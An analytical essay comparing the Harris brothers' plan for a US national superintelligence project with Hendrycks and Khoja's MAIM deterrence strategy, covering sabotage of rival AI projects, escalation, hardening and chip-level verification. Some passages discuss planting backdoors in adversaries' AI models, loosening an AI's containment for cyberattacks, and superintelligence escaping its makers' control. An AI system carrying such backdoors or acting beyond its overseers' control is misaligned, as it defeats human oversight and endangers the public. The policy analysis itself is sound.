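Continuous operations are hard to combine with a threat of retaliation. A threat deters only if the other side is better off holding back. If the United States disrupts Chinese projects whatever China does, China gains little from leaving American projects alone.

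In both interviews, the brothers said a capable state uses the mildest tool that achieves its aim and keeps its best ones hidden. This suggests a partial solution, in which the United States could run low-level operations continuously and save the severe ones for retaliation, so China would still have something to lose. But the capabilities it held back would be the untested ones, which the operators don't trust. A hidden weapon also can't deter China, and an operation mild enough for China to tolerate might not delay it much.

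Hendrycks and Khoja also expect states to act before a crisis. They describe a series of increasingly severe interventions that show a rival how worried other states are. But they tie these interventions to especially dangerous activities, above all an intelligence recursion, so the rival can end the pressure by stopping those activities. The readable parts of the Harrises' plan contain no equivalent condition, so China would apparently face disruption for as long as it remained a competitor.

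### How far a conflict could spread

Harris and Harris write that a race for superintelligence could escalate without limit across every domain of war. They consider physical attacks and even nuclear war possible, but they think the two sides are more likely to keep sabotaging each other's AI projects. They briefly describe this mutual sabotage as a "potentially unstable" equilibrium. The surrounding text suggests that it could be unstable because neither country can settle for a draw if both believe the winner could gain a decisive advantage.

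The Harrises think the United States may be tempted to plant backdoors, which are hidden ways to manipulate a system, in its adversaries' AI models. They think this could prove necessary, but they warn that it could also cause a dangerous loss of control and runaway escalation. The Harrises' text after this warning is redacted. They also cite a former operative of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, who said the worst outcome would be an American superweapon containing a Chinese or Russian backdoor, planted by someone with access to the training data.

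This warning matters for MAIM, although the Harrises don't apply it there. Secretly degrading a training run is one of the milder steps on MAIM's escalation ladder, well below a missile strike. If tampering can make a powerful model uncontrollable, a step that looks mild could cause the disaster MAIM is meant to prevent. Slowing a training run is presumably safer than altering what the model learns, but a saboteur might not be able to predict the effect of either.

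Offensive operations could also weaken America's control over its own AI systems, even if an adversary does nothing. Harris and Harris mention in a note that the project might choose to reduce an AI's containment so that it could support cyberattacks.

### Whether a national project is a provocation

The Harrises accept that delaying China and operating against its projects could cause escalation. But they argue that the current path is dangerous too, since a private company close to superintelligence would draw the same attacks as a national project. National security professionals told them that Russia and China already carry out low-level industrial sabotage in the United States. China is also already spying on American laboratories and building up its own supply chains, so the Harrises doubt that a national project would make it step up these efforts much.

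This is a good answer to people who think leaving superintelligence to private companies would keep the peace, but a less persuasive defense of the offensive program. Even if China would eventually attack a private laboratory, an American campaign against Chinese projects could make the attack come sooner or be more severe. The Harrises judge that acting is very risky and that waiting is even riskier, but they don't estimate either risk.

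Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM in much the same way. They say that many complaints about MAIM are really about racing to superintelligence, which would create pressure for sabotage in any case. Neither defense settles how much danger the proposed policy adds.

### Misjudgment and early strikes

MAIM depends on each government having a roughly accurate view of its rival's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China are likely to misjudge each other. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a push toward superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model design, which wouldn't appear in satellite images. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that had cost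 considerably less to develop than its leading American competitors.

Arnold thinks this uncertainty could start a spiral. Each side would fear that the other might attack as soon as it suspected a breakthrough, so each would have a reason to attack first. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization, also warn about premature attacks based on poor intelligence, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. The three doubt that MAIM's threat would deter a determined state, because such a state would lose its AI program whether it gave in or was attacked.

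Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say the problem exists in any race and that MAIM offers ways to reduce it, including inspections and agreed escalation ladders. These would help, but they require either cooperation or good espionage, and a government close to panic may have neither. They reply to the RAND authors that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state, since threats could still push that state toward less dangerous methods. This is a more modest claim than saying that nobody would attempt the bid.

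Other critics say that MAIM lacks clear red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is one such threshold. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years under most projections, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if necessary.

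They also say that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly what would count, yet no one has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. The Harrises were more pessimistic on The Joe Rogan Experience, where they said that China has planted backdoors in the grid's substations and complained that adversaries generally get away with such things.

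Both could be right, because a vague threat may prevent a catastrophic attack but not the preparations for one. Progress toward superintelligence would probably look more like the preparations, because each step is small and has an innocent explanation.

### Protecting a project without preparing a bid

The Harrises and "Superintelligence Strategy" both favor building large data centers far from cities, partly so that fewer people would die in an attack. The Harrises suggest undeveloped sites in Middle America. They add that a remote site would be harder for spies to watch or infiltrate, and that local government records can reveal sensitive information about a project in a city. These last two advantages would be drawbacks under MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to see what is going on.

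The conflict over hardening is more serious. Cold War strategists often distinguished between protecting missiles and protecting cities. They considered protecting missiles stabilizing, because a country whose missiles could survive a surprise attack had less reason to fire them in a hurry. Protecting cities could have the opposite effect, because it might let a country attack without fear of retaliation.

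A superintelligence project is a valuable target, so protecting it makes a surprise attack less tempting. But under MAIM it is also the source of the threat, and protecting it makes a bid for dominance more likely to succeed.

Two of the RAND critics have since given protection a larger role. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter AI-fueled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. The Harrises' plan also includes protection, but pairs it with a campaign to hold China back.

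That combination would look threatening to China. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardened its project and refused to negotiate despite repeated interventions, its rivals would have ample evidence of belligerent intentions and could consider stronger measures. The Harrises' secure data center would take well over a year to build, so China would have time to act before the defenses were ready.

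The Harrises claim only that China could no longer sabotage the finished site cheaply and in secret, not that the site would be safe from China. China would then have to choose between accepting an American lead and attacking openly. The threat of retaliation is meant to deter an open attack, but it might fail if China's leaders believed the lead would be permanent.

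## Whether deterrence can lead to restraint or agreement

### An American lead or a shared standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a stalemate that would only postpone superintelligence, and they don't want the stalemate to last for decades. While it holds, a state that wants more capable AI has a reason to open its work to inspection, because rivals are less likely to attack a project they understand. The threat of attack also gives each state leverage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments.

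The Harrises also want to buy time, but only for the United States, through a substantial lead over China. Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI, so on their view China would attack American AI projects to prevent such a lead. They do want the Western world to stay at the forefront, though, and they don't say how big an advantage a rival would tolerate. A modest American lead might be compatible with MAIM, but the larger one the Harrises want probably isn't.

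The Harrises argue that a lead helps whether someone worries most about weapons, losing control of AI or the concentration of power. On weapons, they argue that a country that controlled a superintelligence and was willing to use it would have an insurmountable advantage, so coming second could be disastrous. They acknowledge that America's adversaries will think the same way. This argument explains why both America and China might race, but it gives China no reason to accept losing.

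A lead gives the United States time to work on preventing loss of control. Suppose it is 12 months ahead of China and needs nine months of research to make its next system controllable. It can pause development for nine months and still be three months ahead. If the research takes three years, China catches up long before it is finished. The lead also improves safety only if the United States actually pauses, and each month of pausing shortens the lead by a month.

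The Harrises argue that a superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would really be controlled by Xi Jinping, with nobody able to check him. They think an American project would be much more likely to have public oversight. But they also write that American checks and balances "simply fall apart" when faced with superintelligence, and that a political appointee running the project might have more power than any leader in history. A lead would give the United States a chance to design better oversight, but it would still have to do so.

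### If nobody can control the result

The argument about weapons depends on the winner being able to control the superintelligence it builds, and the Harrises aren't sure it could. They discussed the question with 12 current or former researchers at leading AI labs, who typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10 and 80 percent. A dozen opinions are weak evidence for any particular number, but researchers with a financial stake in the labs gave much the same answers as those without one, so they were probably not exaggerating the danger for profit.

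In his 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris said that, with present methods, it isn't clear that superintelligence would give a country much of an advantage, because a system that much smarter than its makers would act independently of them. He thought a country might keep temporary, tenuous control over an AI of roughly human ability, but he compared containing a superintelligence to a toddler trying to contain an adult.

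Moments later, Jeremie Harris called superintelligence "the decisive source of strategic advantage, full stop", though he added that whether anyone could control it was an open question. Jeremie was describing what the technology could do, while Edouard was asking who would benefit. Their statements don't quite contradict each other, but they point toward different policies. If superintelligence is decisive and controllable, building it second is intolerable, but if it can't be controlled, building it first may be no better than building it second.

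The Harrises attach conditions to the race for superintelligence. They warn that if the United States gets very close to superintelligence without the tools to control it, pushing forward could create more problems than it solves. Until a national project is confident that it can solve the control problem, they want it to focus on the narrowest possible tools that would give the United States a lasting advantage over China. They also want the project to be able to halt if the evidence suggests that control will be too difficult.

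The Harrises don't say how much risk should trigger a halt. They are optimistic that researchers can solve control well enough for the project's purposes, and write that the United States can't let fear of failure hold it back in a race with China. A project leader could cite these passages to justify continuing when the evidence was ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, and want the tolerated risk to stay near the three-in-a-million threshold from the first atomic test.

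Narrow tools would reduce the risk of losing control, but they might alarm China just as much. A specialized AI that could disable Chinese infrastructure would be narrow, and it would also be an example of what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance.

### The option not to build

The Harrises want better intelligence on Chinese AI to be a top priority, partly because it might let the United States decide against building superintelligence if control looks unlikely. They call this "a valuable option that currently doesn't exist". The explanation that follows is redacted, but presumably they mean that the United States can't safely stop while it can't tell whether China is continuing.

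This is close to MAIM's standoff. In both cases a government holds back because it fears losing control, and it can risk doing so because it can see what its rival is doing. But intelligence gathering alone wouldn't stop a Chinese project, so the United States would still need a credible threat of sabotage.

Under MAIM, China could also see into American projects and disable them, so it wouldn't have to trust the United States to hold back. The Harrises, however, want to make American projects much harder to observe and attack. China would then have little reason to believe that American restraint would last, because the United States could abandon it whenever its control research improved. Harris and Harris do accept, in the exception they credit to Hendrycks, that each country might be trying only to stop the other. In the readable text, they don't connect this possibility with the option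 not to build.

### The case against an agreement now

The Harrises reject the idea of a US-China agreement on restraint for now, although one might make American restraint easier for China to believe. They write that no national security professional they have spoken to takes cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously, because the trust gap is too great.

The Harrises write, for example, that Russia began systematically violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in the mid-2000s and now has active battalions equipped with medium-range nuclear missiles. They also write that China is building a nuclear arsenal that will soon rival America's, along with an underground command complex big enough to hold ten Pentagons. Several sources told them that China won't discuss the nuclear buildup with foreign diplomats, or even acknowledge it.

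The Russian example is evidence of cheating, but the treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so it mostly shows the danger of promises that nobody checks. The Chinese example shows secrecy but not cheating, because no treaty limits the size of China's arsenal. The Harrises' sources also came largely from professions that deal with China as an adversary. But Jeremie Harris said on The Cognitive Revolution that State Department officials with firsthand experience of China also saw no possible deal under current circumstances.

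Hendrycks and colleagues trust unverified treaties little more than the Harrises do, and add that states will break their commitments unless someone threatens force. They disagree with the Harrises mainly about what has to come first. The Harrises won't rely on an agreement until it can be verified, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could push rivals who still distrust each other into accepting verification.

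### Labenz's objection

In the 2025 interview, Labenz told the brothers that their report struck him more as a warning than a manual. In his introduction to the episode, he argued that securing a national project would require compromising core American values and centralizing power. He would prefer to try to rebuild trust with China, however unlikely that is to work, because humans have far more in common with each other than with AIs.

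Jeremie replied that other readers had made the opposite complaint, asking why the brothers were telling people to build superintelligence. Edouard called the report "a bit of a Rorschach test". He said their main conclusion was that most of the security measures were worth taking with or without a national project.

This doesn't really answer Labenz, who asked whether the country should be racing at all. But his preferred policy needs security too, because an agreement to stop would be worth much less if someone could steal the most advanced model and keep developing it.

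Labenz also wondered whether one lab leader could get others to pull back by publicly quitting the race. Edouard thought that might have a sobering effect if the leader also published evidence of a model behaving in frightening ways. Jeremie expected the race to continue, because China would already have stolen the model and an American administration would still have to decide whether to trust Beijing.

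Near the end of the interview, Labenz asked what the United States and China would need before they could strike a "grand bargain". Jeremie said they would need the ability to verify. Until that exists, he said, the United States has to treat China as an intelligent and committed adversary.

### What verification would have to show

The Harrises have in mind on-chip verification, in which tamper-resistant hardware would let states check how a rival uses its AI chips without having to trust the rival. One version is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Jeremie described an enclosure that would keep people from tampering with a chip, or at least show inspectors that someone had tried. A second chip inside the enclosure would check the AI chip's inputs and outputs. The report also mentions remote shutdown.

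To enforce a ban on superintelligence, such a system would have to show that a country's chips were doing only permitted work and that nobody had altered the equipment. It would have to cover Chinese-made chips as well as American ones. It would not reveal chips that a government had never declared, so inspectors and spies would still have to look for those.

Some of the verification technology already exists. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Nvidia's H100 chip has built-in security features that could be adapted through firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. A chip could then estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from known landmarks, and disable itself if it had been taken into a prohibited country. They propose this mainly to stop smuggling. Proving what a hostile government has done with chips in its own data center is much harder,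 so the Harrises could still be right that adequate verification is years away.

Edouard said his contacts doubted that any enclosure could withstand sustained attack by a state that fully controlled it, even though a cheater might have to break open a million of them to get a useful amount of computing power. He considered success a remote possibility but thought the attempt worth "a few billion bucks". Jeremie worried more about time, because designing, manufacturing and debugging chips is slow. The brothers hope AI will speed this up, and they want a national superintelligence project to include the work.

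The Harrises want to prepare for superintelligence that could arrive within a few years, possibly before the hardware that would make an agreement enforceable. A stalemate of the kind "Superintelligence Strategy" describes could provide time to develop that hardware. An American lead could too, but only if the United States used it to wait for the hardware. Using AI to design the hardware faster might mean building more powerful AI first.

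### Jeremie Harris in 2026

Jeremie Harris returned to these questions in February 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*. His view of China had hardly changed. Labenz suggested that American AI companies were now racing to the bottom, driven more by rivalry with each other than by China. Harris agreed that they were, but said no government could regulate the companies without first dealing with international competition. If the next model could design bioweapons, he said, someone would need the power to call a "tactical halt", and a Chinese program six or 12 months behind would limit how long the halt could last.

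Labenz's point is a problem for the Harrises' case for a national lead over China. If American companies are competing mainly with each other, they may not use that lead to slow down and work on control unless a government makes them.

Harris distrusts treaties because he thinks they reflect power, and that countries keep them when they have little to gain by breaking them. He said the nuclear powers reduced their arsenals when each could still destroy the planet several times over, and that bans on chemical and biological weapons have often held because those weapons add little to what armies can do with artillery and guns. An AI treaty would be harder to keep, he argued, because it would require inspections of chip stockpiles and close supervision of the algorithms each country runs, and he didn't see enough trust for that.

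By Edouard's account, though, a treaty might hold if building superintelligence gained a country nothing. That could happen if both governments came to share his doubts about control, or if each expected the other to ruin its project before completion. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes MAIM as a way to create that second expectation.

Harris instead emphasized offensive options. If China could threaten to shut down the American power grid, he wanted the United States to be able to do the same in Beijing, and to turn the power back on as a way to de-escalate. He acknowledged the resemblance to mutual assured destruction and mentioned Hendrycks's version only in passing. Harris's example is closer to nuclear deterrence than Hendrycks's version is, because it threatens a society rather than an AI project.

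He stressed that the United States needed to have these options but didn't need to use them. That is milder than the 2025 report's call for offensive operations from the start. He may have softened his position or may only have been describing the most severe options, and one remark in a live interview isn't enough to tell which.

Seven months later, on September 25, 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November.
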